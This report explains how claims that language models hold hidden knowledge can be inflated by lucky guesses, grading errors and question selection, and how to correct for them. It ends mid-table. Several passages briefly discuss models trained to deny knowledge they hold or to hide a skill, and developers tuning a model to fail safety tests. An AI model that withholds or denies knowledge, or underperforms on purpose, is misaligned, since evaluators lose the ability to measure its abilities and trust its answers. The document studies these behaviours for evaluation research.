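# Apparent hidden knowledge in language models: how selection, grading errors and the choice of questions mislead, and how to test for them

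## What does it mean to say that a language model knows more than it says?

Hidden knowledge in a language model is information that the model demonstrably holds but does not give when asked in the ordinary way. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives; chatbots run on such models. Researchers look for hidden knowledge by elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show what it knows or can do. They reword the question, ask it many times, train the model a little further, or alter its internal workings while it runs. Often a model that had failed a question then answers it correctly, and the researchers conclude that it knew the answer all along. They may be right, but a model can also give correct answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

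The conclusion matters to a debate about what training adds. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, argue that a model already has the capacity for most tasks before it is adapted to them, and that adaptation only pushes it in the right direction. They added a set of numbers to each layer of a model's computation, the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised mean accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a standard method of further training reached 74.5%. The same kind of addition could also store an arbitrary lookup table, which no model could have held beforehand, so they count a capacity as already present only if the addition works on inputs not used in training.

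The question also matters in safety testing, because a test that misses an ability understates the risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised evaluators in its 2024 guidelines to estimate what a model could do with moderate further elicitation. Users may find better prompts, a thief may retrain a stolen model, and a developer may have tuned a model to fail the test. The guidelines also list lucky guesses and faulty automatic scoring among the things that can distort a result.

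### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, based on all the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with only four possible next tokens:

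| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy system always looks up the order. The resulting text is called the greedy answer, and under fixed conditions it is the same every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the toy system would do something other than look up the order in about 36% of draws. A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding, while a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. With either method, the chosen token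 is added to the text and the model scores the options for the next one, until the answer is complete. Because each choice affects the later ones, one different token near the start can change the whole answer.

A single answer therefore shows very little of what the model computed. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.40 for "Sydney", 0.35 for "Canberra" and 0.25 for "The", which always leads to "The capital is Canberra". Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, gives Sydney. But 60% of the probability is on Canberra, split between two wordings, so a researcher who sampled a hundred answers would see about sixty correct ones.

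Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that each greedy choice is best only for that step, since a likely word may follow an unlikely one. If the most likely first token has probability 0.6 but none of its continuations exceeds 0.3, the greedy answer has a probability of at most 0.18. A first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 would give an answer with probability 0.36.

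Sampled answers can be worse than the greedy one. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) describes a school mathematics question that one model solved under greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. But a researcher who puts the same question to the unchanged model many times (unaided resampling) can estimate how probable each answer is. This works because drawing each token in turn from the model's own probabilities is exactly equivalent to drawing whole answers from its distribution over answers, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. She can also compute the probability of a particular wording directly, in a single run of the model and without sampling, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does.

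### Three claims that share the name

People who say that a model has hidden knowledge may mean that it gives the right answer, but only rarely, that it never gives the answer although its internal states contain it, or that it withholds the answer. Each claim needs different evidence.

Rare production is the easiest to observe and the easiest to over-interpret. The evidence has to include how often the right answer appears when the model is resampled without help, and how often it would appear if the model were guessing. Suppose the question is which company made a certain bus. If the right company appears in 3 of 100 samples, and some thirty other companies appear about as often, the model is naming companies at random. If the right one appears 30 times, a popular wrong one 35 times and no other more than twice, the model has information that its greedy answer does not show. Recording only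 that the right answer appeared at least once does not distinguish these cases. The share of questions with at least one right answer in k attempts, called pass@k, tends to rise with k even for a model that guesses.

If a model never produces an answer, evidence that it knows the answer must come from its internal computations. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the numbers a model computes while producing an output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, report questions on which a probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although none of 1,000 samples from the model contained it. Such a result needs a probe that works on questions it was not trained on and that reveals more than the model's output probabilities do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do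 Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid, and it answered YES to every one. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe would score the valid one higher about 96% of the time, but the gap between the model's own output scores for YES and NO already did so about 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, so most of the knowledge was already in the output scores and a badly placed cut-off had hidden it.

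*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes another way a probe can mislead. It may pick up features of the question, such as its subject area, that any model reading the question would register. If a probe has learned that the model usually gets questions about obscure record labels wrong, it can predict errors well without finding the answer to any question.

A model withholds an answer when it could give it in the ordinary way but does not because someone trained or instructed it not to. The evidence for this is that the model succeeds at a task it can do only if it has the information, but refuses to give that information or denies having it when asked directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model to answer as if it knew the user's gender and to deny knowing it. They then gave it questions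 with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender and could not be worked out from the wording. The trained model did far better than the original, and about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender, so it had the information. Researchers can use the same design for abilities, by training a model to hide a skill and then checking whether a method can recover it. Nobody outside the developer knows what training suppressed in an ordinary commercial model, and a wrong answer followed by a right one does not show that training suppressed anything.

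### Selection and navigation

Whichever claim is at issue, it matters how the right answer was found. A traveller who has forgotten the three-digit code of her suitcase can try every combination until the lock opens. Opening it this way doesn't show that she knew the code, because she needed the lock to identify it. Another traveller remembers that she sets all her locks to her old house number and opens each of her suitcases on the first try, which does show that she knew the code.

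The first traveller uses selection, which means choosing among outputs, prompts, random seeds or altered models by a score that depends on correctness. The second uses navigation, which means getting the model to answer new questions correctly by a procedure fixed in advance, without the answer key (the list of reference answers). These are this report's working terms, not an established pair. Many methods combine the two. For example, a researcher may use the answer key for one set of questions to choose a prompt, then apply that prompt unchanged to questions that played no part in the choice. Her result on the new questions is evidence of navigation, even though she chose the prompt by selection.

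### The case of the 400 questions

A researcher collects 400 short-answer questions that a model got wrong. For each question, she creates 50 versions of the model by making small random changes to the numbers inside it, and records one output from each version. She calls a question unlocked if her grader marks any of the 50 outputs correct. She reports that 240 questions, or 60%, were unlocked, and concludes that the model already knew those answers and that the changes released them.

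The researcher and her figures are invented, but the technique is close to one in use. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, kept those that scored best on a small set of questions, and had those copies vote on the answers to other questions. They describe the selection stage as "essentially Best-of-N in weight-space", where best-of-N means making N attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. Their final scores come from questions they didn't use for selection, whereas the invented researcher consults the answer key for the same questions she reports results on.

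Some of her 240 may well be knowledge. Several other things could have put a question on the list:

- Luck. She collected 20,000 outputs, and 240 correct ones, each on a different question, would be enough for her headline. That is 1.2% of the total.
- Wrong answers that the grader accepted. It had 50 chances per question to make that mistake, and one was enough.
- Right answers that the grader had rejected the first time because of their form. When Gan and Isola broke down their results on 1,319 school mathematics questions, answers that had only needed a different format made up 19.0% of the set and newly corrected answers 12.3%.
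- Ordinary variation. The unchanged model might have given the same right answers if she had asked it 50 times. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that on a number puzzle a vote among ordinary samples from an unaltered model scored 92.1%, against 91.7% for the vote among altered copies and 66.6% for the greedy answer. On a chemistry task the altered copies kept a clear lead, so this does not account for everything.
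- The way she chose the questions. A set made up of one-off failures takes in questions that the model usually gets right, along with any whose reference answer is itself wrong. Questions with only a few plausible answers are easy to hit in 50 tries.

Without an answer key, she could not say which of the 50 outputs to believe on a new question. The model may still have the knowledge, but her procedure found the right answers by selection, and she has not yet tested it for navigation. The causes can also overlap on a single question, since a lucky guess may be an answer that the unchanged model would have given on its third try. The total of 240 is compatible with a great deal of hidden knowledge or with none.

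## How many right answers would guessing produce?

The researcher's total of 240 unlocked questions out of 400 means little until we know how many a model with no relevant knowledge would unlock with 50 attempts at each. That number can be large, and it depends on the chance that a single guess is right and on how often the model repeats its guesses.

### The formula for k attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a question is correct, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

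pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of questions, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the set.

Suppose each of the researcher's outputs has a 1% chance of giving the right answer by luck. Since 0.99^50 is about 0.605, 50 attempts per question would produce at least one right answer for 39.5% of her questions, or about 158 of the 400, even if the model knew none of the answers. A 1.8% chance would produce all 240 successes. This is above the minimum of 1.2% because lucky answers often fall on questions that already have one, and each question counts only once.

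In a real experiment p is unknown, and researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They make n attempts at a question, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an estimator without this bias:

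1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If one of five attempts is correct, six of the ten possible pairs leave it out, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The shortcut underestimates pass@2 for a model that is right half the time, whose true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts yield zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For those three outcomes, the shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.75. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems with Codex, a model trained on computer code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

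If none of the n attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, but p may still be above zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) took problems on which a model had scored 0% and gave the unchanged model 128 new attempts at each. The model solved about 19.5% of them. A method said to make such problems solvable with 128 attempts has to solve more than that.

### Why the total can rise for thousands of attempts

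Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their title alludes to the theorem that a monkey typing at random for ever would eventually produce any given text. Their name for pass@k was coverage, and it rose on all five of their tasks:

| Model and task | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
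| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% with 100 | 98.44% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |

On the software tasks, tests could identify a working solution, so the extra coverage was usable. On MATH, the experimenters needed the answer key to find the correct attempts. Without the key, majority voting or a model that scores answers raised accuracy at most from 40.50% to 41.41%, while Llama's coverage climbed to 98.44% over the same increase in attempts.

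The Pythia result is the most surprising, because Pythia-160M is a very small model that almost never solves a MATH problem on one try. The 57% may not reflect large hidden abilities, since every Pythia model, including one about 75 times larger, scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The type of answer may also matter, because a MATH answer is often a short number that a model can get right by chance, while a contest answer is a whole program.

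They found that coverage often follows a curve of the form exp(−a·k^(−b)), where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. A power law of this kind rises slowly for a very long time. This seems odd because the probability of failing a single question, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of p across questions. Each question follows the exponential rule, but a benchmark can include many questions with a tiny p, and models keep solving more of these long after they have solved all the easier ones.

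Consider a benchmark with four equal groups of questions, whose values of p are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001:

| Attempts per question | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 2.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 68.2% | 90.8% |

From 10 attempts on, each tenfold increase adds roughly 25 points, because the model becomes likely to answer one more group of questions correctly at least once. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large k, the power law with exponent b appears if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. They tested this explanation on Pythia's MATH results and on repeated attempts to make commercial models break their safety rules.

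This derivation does not depend on why p has a particular value. A question may have a p of 0.001 because the model rarely completes a difficult argument, or because it guesses a random whole number from 0 to 999. The coverage curve is the same in both cases, so its smooth rise is not evidence of knowledge.

### What changes when guesses repeat

The figure of 158 assumed that every output was a fresh guess with the same 1% chance of success. Real models have favourite answers. Suppose that each question has 100 equally plausible answers and that the model cannot tell which is right. It then has a 1% chance of success on any one attempt, however it guesses, but its total after 50 attempts depends heavily on how it guesses:

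| How the model guesses | Questions unlocked after 50 attempts | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer every time | 1% | 4 |
| Picks at random among 5 favourites | 5% | 20 |
| Picks at random among all 100 | 39.5% | 158 |
| Never repeats an answer | 50% | 200 |

With five favourites, the right answer is among them on only 5% of questions. The model is almost certain to give it eventually on those questions, but will never give it on the others, however many attempts it makes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that if p varies between questions, coverage after more than one attempt is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

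Differences between attempts at the same question have the opposite effect. If the 50 altered copies of the researcher's model tend to give different answers from one another, they cover more of the 100 possibilities than 50 samples from one model would. Her random changes could then raise the total just by making the guesses more varied. In ordinary sampling, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred, which they attributed to the greater diversity of samples at the higher temperature. A comparison of two methods should therefore report how many attempts each one made and how many distinct answers it produced.

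### A baseline that ignores the question

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested whether guessing, rather than a small model's "hidden potential", could explain the results Brown and colleagues got from repeated sampling. Their baseline takes the k most frequent answers in a benchmark's training set and submits the same list for every test question. For MATH, the list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10, and 85% of the 100 most frequent answers are whole numbers.

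They used the same 128 MATH problems as Brown and colleagues and the same stored outputs from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models. They also took 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions on 24 kinds of relation, such as the position a footballer plays, and sampled 1,000 answers each from two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models. For EntityQuestions, the guessing list came from training questions about the same relation, so the baseline's guesses were the right kind of answer.

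To show what sampling adds, they rescaled coverage:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

A value of 0 means the model did no better than the list, and 1 means it solved everything. On MATH, all eight Pythia models scored below zero. The list solved 73% of the problems with 1,000 guesses, while Pythia-160M solved 57% of the same problems with 10,000 attempts. Nine of the ten correct answers that the experimenters read from the largest Pythia model had faulty reasoning.

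Stronger models did beat the list on MATH. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97%, a normalised coverage of about 0.89. Yona and colleagues then combined the model's first 10 answers with 990 from the list, and this mixture reached 91%. They concluded that models either know an answer or cannot do much better than informed guessing. Their figures support a weaker version of this claim. Sampling beat the list by 24 points and the mixture recovered 18 of them, so the other six came only from samples after the first 10. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampling reached 94% and the mixture 87%, so a third of its advantage over the list came from those later samples.

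Averaged across relations in EntityQuestions, the list of common answers eventually overtook every model, but results differed between relations. The number of different training answers per relation ranges from 52 to 9,608. In a breakdown of six relations for Gemini Flash, the list did better on the two with the fewest possible answers, and repeated sampling did better on the two with the most, where such a list is least useful.

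The baseline can be too strong. It takes its guesses from the benchmark's training answers, which the model may never have seen, and it never repeats a guess. A model that knows a fifth of the answers and otherwise repeats a few common guesses could score below the baseline. A score below zero therefore shows only that the coverage figure is not evidence of knowledge. The baseline can also be too weak. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about which land mammal has the longest tail. "Giraffe" is not a common answer in the training set, but guessing one land mammal after another will eventually produce it.

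### The first correction to the 400 questions

The rescaling has a simple meaning if each question is either one that the model knows or one on which it guesses. Let x be the share it knows and g the share of the others that it hits by luck. The total is then x + (1 − x)g, and solving for x gives the formula for normalised coverage. For the researcher's results, with a lucky-hit rate of 1%, g is 0.395 and

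x = (0.60 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) ≈ 0.34

So about 136 of her 240 unlocked questions would reflect something other than luck, and the other 104 would be due to luck. That second figure is lower than 158 because the model has fewer questions left to guess on. The estimate of 136 still includes any wrong answers that her grader accepted, which need a separate correction.

The estimate also depends heavily on the lucky-hit rate. It is 232 questions at a rate of 0.1%, 194 at 0.5%, 59 at 1.5% and zero at 1.8%. A researcher who has not measured this rate cannot say how much of her result is luck.

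### Which answers are easy to guess

The type of answer gives a first idea of the rate. The table assumes that all the options are equally likely and that each guess is a fresh random draw:

| Type of answer | One guess | 50 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 4.8% | 91% | almost 100% |
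| Name from a list of 52 | 1.9% | 62% | almost 100% |
| Year within a known century | 1% | 39.5% | almost 100% |
| Whole number from −100 to 100 | 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| Day of the year | 0.27% | 13% | 94% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| Name from a list of 9,608 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Full date within a known century | 0.003% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Long computer program | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

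Many answers in a free-form benchmark can be easy to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the answers to about 7,400 MATH training problems by form. Whole numbers from −10 to 10 made up 24.4%, and other whole numbers between −100 and 100 made up another 23.0%. Including simple fractions, percentages and answers from a listed set, 55.95% of the problems had answers from a small range. Their guess rates assume that all options are equally likely, but answers such as 2 and 1 are especially common, so a guesser who knew this would do better.

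Partial knowledge also makes guessing easier. A model that knows only the decade of an event has a 10% chance of naming the right year, and 50 such guesses would include it 99.5% of the time. With one attempt, exact grading gives little credit for this partial knowledge. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes the same point about counting tasks, where a model that knows only the rough size of a number gets no credit unless it gives the exact value. With many attempts, a model can get full credit for the year when it knows only the decade.

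### Measuring the guess rate and reducing it

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of probability exercises whose test answers took only 30 different values. An ordinary model solved every exercise at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among the 30 values would solve over 99% of the exercises with only 150 attempts at each. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which uses pass@k to measure the limits of models' reasoning, acknowledges that guessing in mathematics can become pronounced as k, the number of attempts, grows.

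One response is to limit k, the number of attempts at each question. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Even with that limit, random guesses at a whole number from −10 to 10 succeed 79% of the time. Choosing questions whose answers are harder to guess works better. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) removes 14 questions from a difficult exam because they asked for a yes or no, listed the options, or asked how many of several statements were true. It also uses competition problems with answers from 0 to 999, which are fairly safe from lucky guesses with 50 attempts but not with 1,000.

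For questions that remain guessable, the guessing baseline should have the same number of attempts as the method under test. The researcher can build one from her own outputs by grading the 50 outputs for each question against the reference answer to another question of the same kind, such as another that asks for a year. Unless the two questions happen to share an answer, any match is luck, and the baseline contains as many repeated answers as her method produces. The baseline will be too low where the wording of a question narrows the options, as in the land mammal example, so a list of plausible answers to each question is a useful second check.

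She should also report coverage for every number of attempts up to 50. One model might guess, with a 1.8% chance of being right on every question, while another has a 30% chance on 136 questions and a 1% chance on the rest. Both would reach about 60% coverage after 50 attempts, but the guessing model would have about 2% after one attempt and 17% after ten, compared with 11% and 39% for the other. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly reports results for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, because a change to a model can raise its single-attempt score while lowering its coverage at 256.

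Another approach is to require more than one correct answer per question. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. At a lucky-hit rate of 1%, fewer than one of the 400 questions should have four or more correct outputs out of 50, so a large group of such questions would be hard to explain by scattered guesses. For multiple-choice questions with five options, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the probability of guessing right ten times out of ten at about one in ten million. That calculation assumes the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the same option will be right all ten times on one question in five, so the experimenter has to change the order of the options between attempts.

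## How much do grading errors add?

If the researcher's grader made no mistakes, an estimated 136 of her 240 unlocked questions reflect more than luck. But if 1% of guesses are right and the grader also accepts 1% of wrong answers, more than 240 questions would count as unlocked even for a model that knows none of the answers.

### How graders work and how they fail

Every common way of grading can fail in both directions:

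| Grader | A wrong answer it may accept | A right answer it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference answer | One that matches a mistaken reference | "Canberra, Australia" when the answer key has "Canberra" |
| Search for the reference answer anywhere in the output | "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" | A different spelling or a synonym |
| Test suite for a program | A program that fails only on inputs outside the tests | A working program that lacks a function name the tests expect |
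| Judge (a language model) | The right surname with the wrong first name | A correct answer in an unusual form |
| People | A plausible answer that nobody looked up | A correct answer outside their expertise |

An intervention can change how often these errors occur. For example, randomly altering a model's internal numbers may make it ramble, and a long output that names many candidates is more likely to contain the reference answer. A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer when run twice.

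A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Its false positive rate is 1 minus its specificity.

### Why errors matter most when right answers are rare

Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 3%, and that 2% of 10,000 outputs are right. The grader accepts 190 of the 200 right outputs and 294 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Only 190 of the 484 accepted outputs, or about 39%, are right. The same grader does much better when right answers are common:

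| Outputs that are right | Outputs the grader accepts | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% | 97% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 78% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 14% |

A high rate of agreement with people can hide this problem. In the 2% case, the grader is right about 97% of all outputs, even though most of the outputs it accepts are wrong. A grader that rejected everything would be right about 98% of them.

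Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true share of right answers at which the two kinds of error cancel out. It equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the share of right answers rejected. For this grader, that is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 37.5%. The raw score is too high when the true share is below 37.5% and too low when it is above. Experiments on hidden knowledge usually fall well below such a point, because they start from questions the model got wrong.

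### Finishing the 400-question sum

Suppose again that each of the researcher's outputs has a 1% chance of being right by luck. Her grader accepts all right answers, but it also accepts 1% of wrong ones. The chance that it accepts any one output is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199

Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9801^50, or 63.4%. A model with no knowledge would therefore have at least one answer accepted on about 254 of the 400 questions, more than the 240 she reported. The grading errors have the same effect as doubling the number of guesses to 100, since 0.9801 is 0.99 squared.

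Her result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. The last column below applies the earlier correction for guessing, with grading errors now included in the lucky-hit rate:

| False positive rate | Questions unlocked with no knowledge | Questions left from her 240 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 158 | 136 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 122 |
| 0.25% | 186 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 60 |
| 0.8% | 238 | 5 |
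| 1% | 254 | none |

Both rates are assumptions, so the calculation does not rule out hidden knowledge in her model. But a grader error rate that most people would consider excellent is enough to remove her evidence for it.

### Random errors and fixed errors

The figure of 254 assumes that the grader has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake on each wrong output. Whether this is realistic depends on what causes the mistakes.

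Even if the model makes no lucky guesses and repeats its original wrong answer to each question in all 50 outputs, a judge whose verdicts vary at random has 50 chances to accept that answer. About 158 questions would then be unlocked, although the model's answers have not changed. A grader that always gives the same verdict on the same answer would unlock none, because it had already rejected that answer when the researcher compiled her list.

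A consistent grader can still be wrong about particular answers. For example, it might accept 1% of the distinct wrong answers that a model could give. If the 50 outputs for each question contain five new wrong answers, about 20 questions will be unlocked. With 50 new wrong answers per question, the number rises to 158. An intervention that makes outputs more varied therefore produces more grading errors as well as more lucky guesses. The errors could instead all come from four faulty questions on which the grader accepts any answer. The false positive rate would still be 1%, but only those four questions would be unlocked, however many attempts the model makes.

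A researcher can remove much of the random error by grading each distinct answer to a question once and reusing the verdict. She can also take a majority of three verdicts. If a judge accepts each wrong answer 1% of the time, independently on each run, a majority of three accepts it about 0.03% of the time. Over 50 attempts at each question, the majority would wrongly accept at least one answer on about 6 questions, compared with 158 for a single verdict.

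Voting does not help when the errors have a common cause. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time, and a larger panel does so even more often. Using different judges does not help if they tend to accept the same wrong answers, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can then make a wrong answer more likely to pass. It also recommends remeasuring a grader's error rates whenever the model under test changes.

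### Resampling until the tests pass

Grading errors also limit what repeated sampling can achieve when a program has to pass tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a small original test suite and a much larger extended one. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs, and the extended tests to check which accepted programs worked. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

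Some accepted programs were wrong. For example, one task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

More attempts cannot solve this problem. If a user keeps sampling until a program passes, the chance that the program is right equals the share of passing programs that are right. In the earlier example with 2% right outputs, that share is 39% however many attempts the user allows. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share was lower for weaker models and rose almost linearly with how often a model solved a task at the first attempt. Some of the weaker models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited resampling.

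They also found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew. This happens even though later programs are no worse than earlier ones, because models solve the easy tasks early and later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt and no chance on 300 others, and the tests accept 1% of wrong programs. After one attempt at each task, about 54 tasks have an accepted program, and 50 of those programs are right. If the model instead makes up to 50 attempts at each task, stopping at the first accepted program, 218 tasks have an accepted program, but only 99 of those programs are right.

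To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, all four models they examined did best with five attempts or fewer. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not identify why. They tested only programming tasks, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

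Of the researcher's 400 questions, those first marked correct on the fortieth attempt are more likely to have been graded wrongly than those first marked correct on the second.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a researcher knows her grader's sensitivity and specificity, she can work back from the share of outputs it accepted to the share that were right:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

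Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 4.84% of outputs, with a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 95%:

(0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0184 / 0.92 = 0.02

This recovers the true figure of 2%.

The formula applies to shares of outputs, but the researcher's 60% is a share of questions. She cannot combine it with error rates per output, because a 1% false positive rate per output becomes 39.5% per question after 50 independent attempts. If she uses error rates per question and assumes a sensitivity of 100%, the formula takes the same form as normalised coverage.

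In practice, she has to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the outputs. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot when right answers are rare. If she estimated the false positive rate at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected share would be 3.1%, and at 4% it would be 0.9%.

Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the main results. In a simulation with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals built on the raw score almost never did.

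Their method can be used to work out how many labels a rare-answer experiment needs. Suppose people label 500 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, and the grader had accepted 15 of the wrong outputs and 38 of the right ones. If the grader accepted 4.84% of 20,000 outputs overall, the interval for the true share of right outputs runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. So even 540 labels barely show that the model was ever right. The real interval would be wider, since the calculation treats outputs as independent and the researcher's outputs come in groups of 50 per question. Most of the labels should go to wrong outputs, because the false positive rate causes nearly all the uncertainty. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the split here would be about 15 wrong outputs to every right one.

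Correcting a judge's errors does not always give a better estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. None was accurate enough for its corrected results to improve on an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier set of comparisons, one judge was accurate enough.

The formula is unreliable when the grader is little better than chance. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When the denominator is close to 0, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. If the grader accepts a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false positive rate, the corrected share is negative.

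A less obvious failure occurs when a researcher measures the error rates on one model and applies them to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the second model is right more or less often, as long as the grader treats right answers alike and wrong answers alike whichever model gave them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that condition does not hold. He compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

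| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

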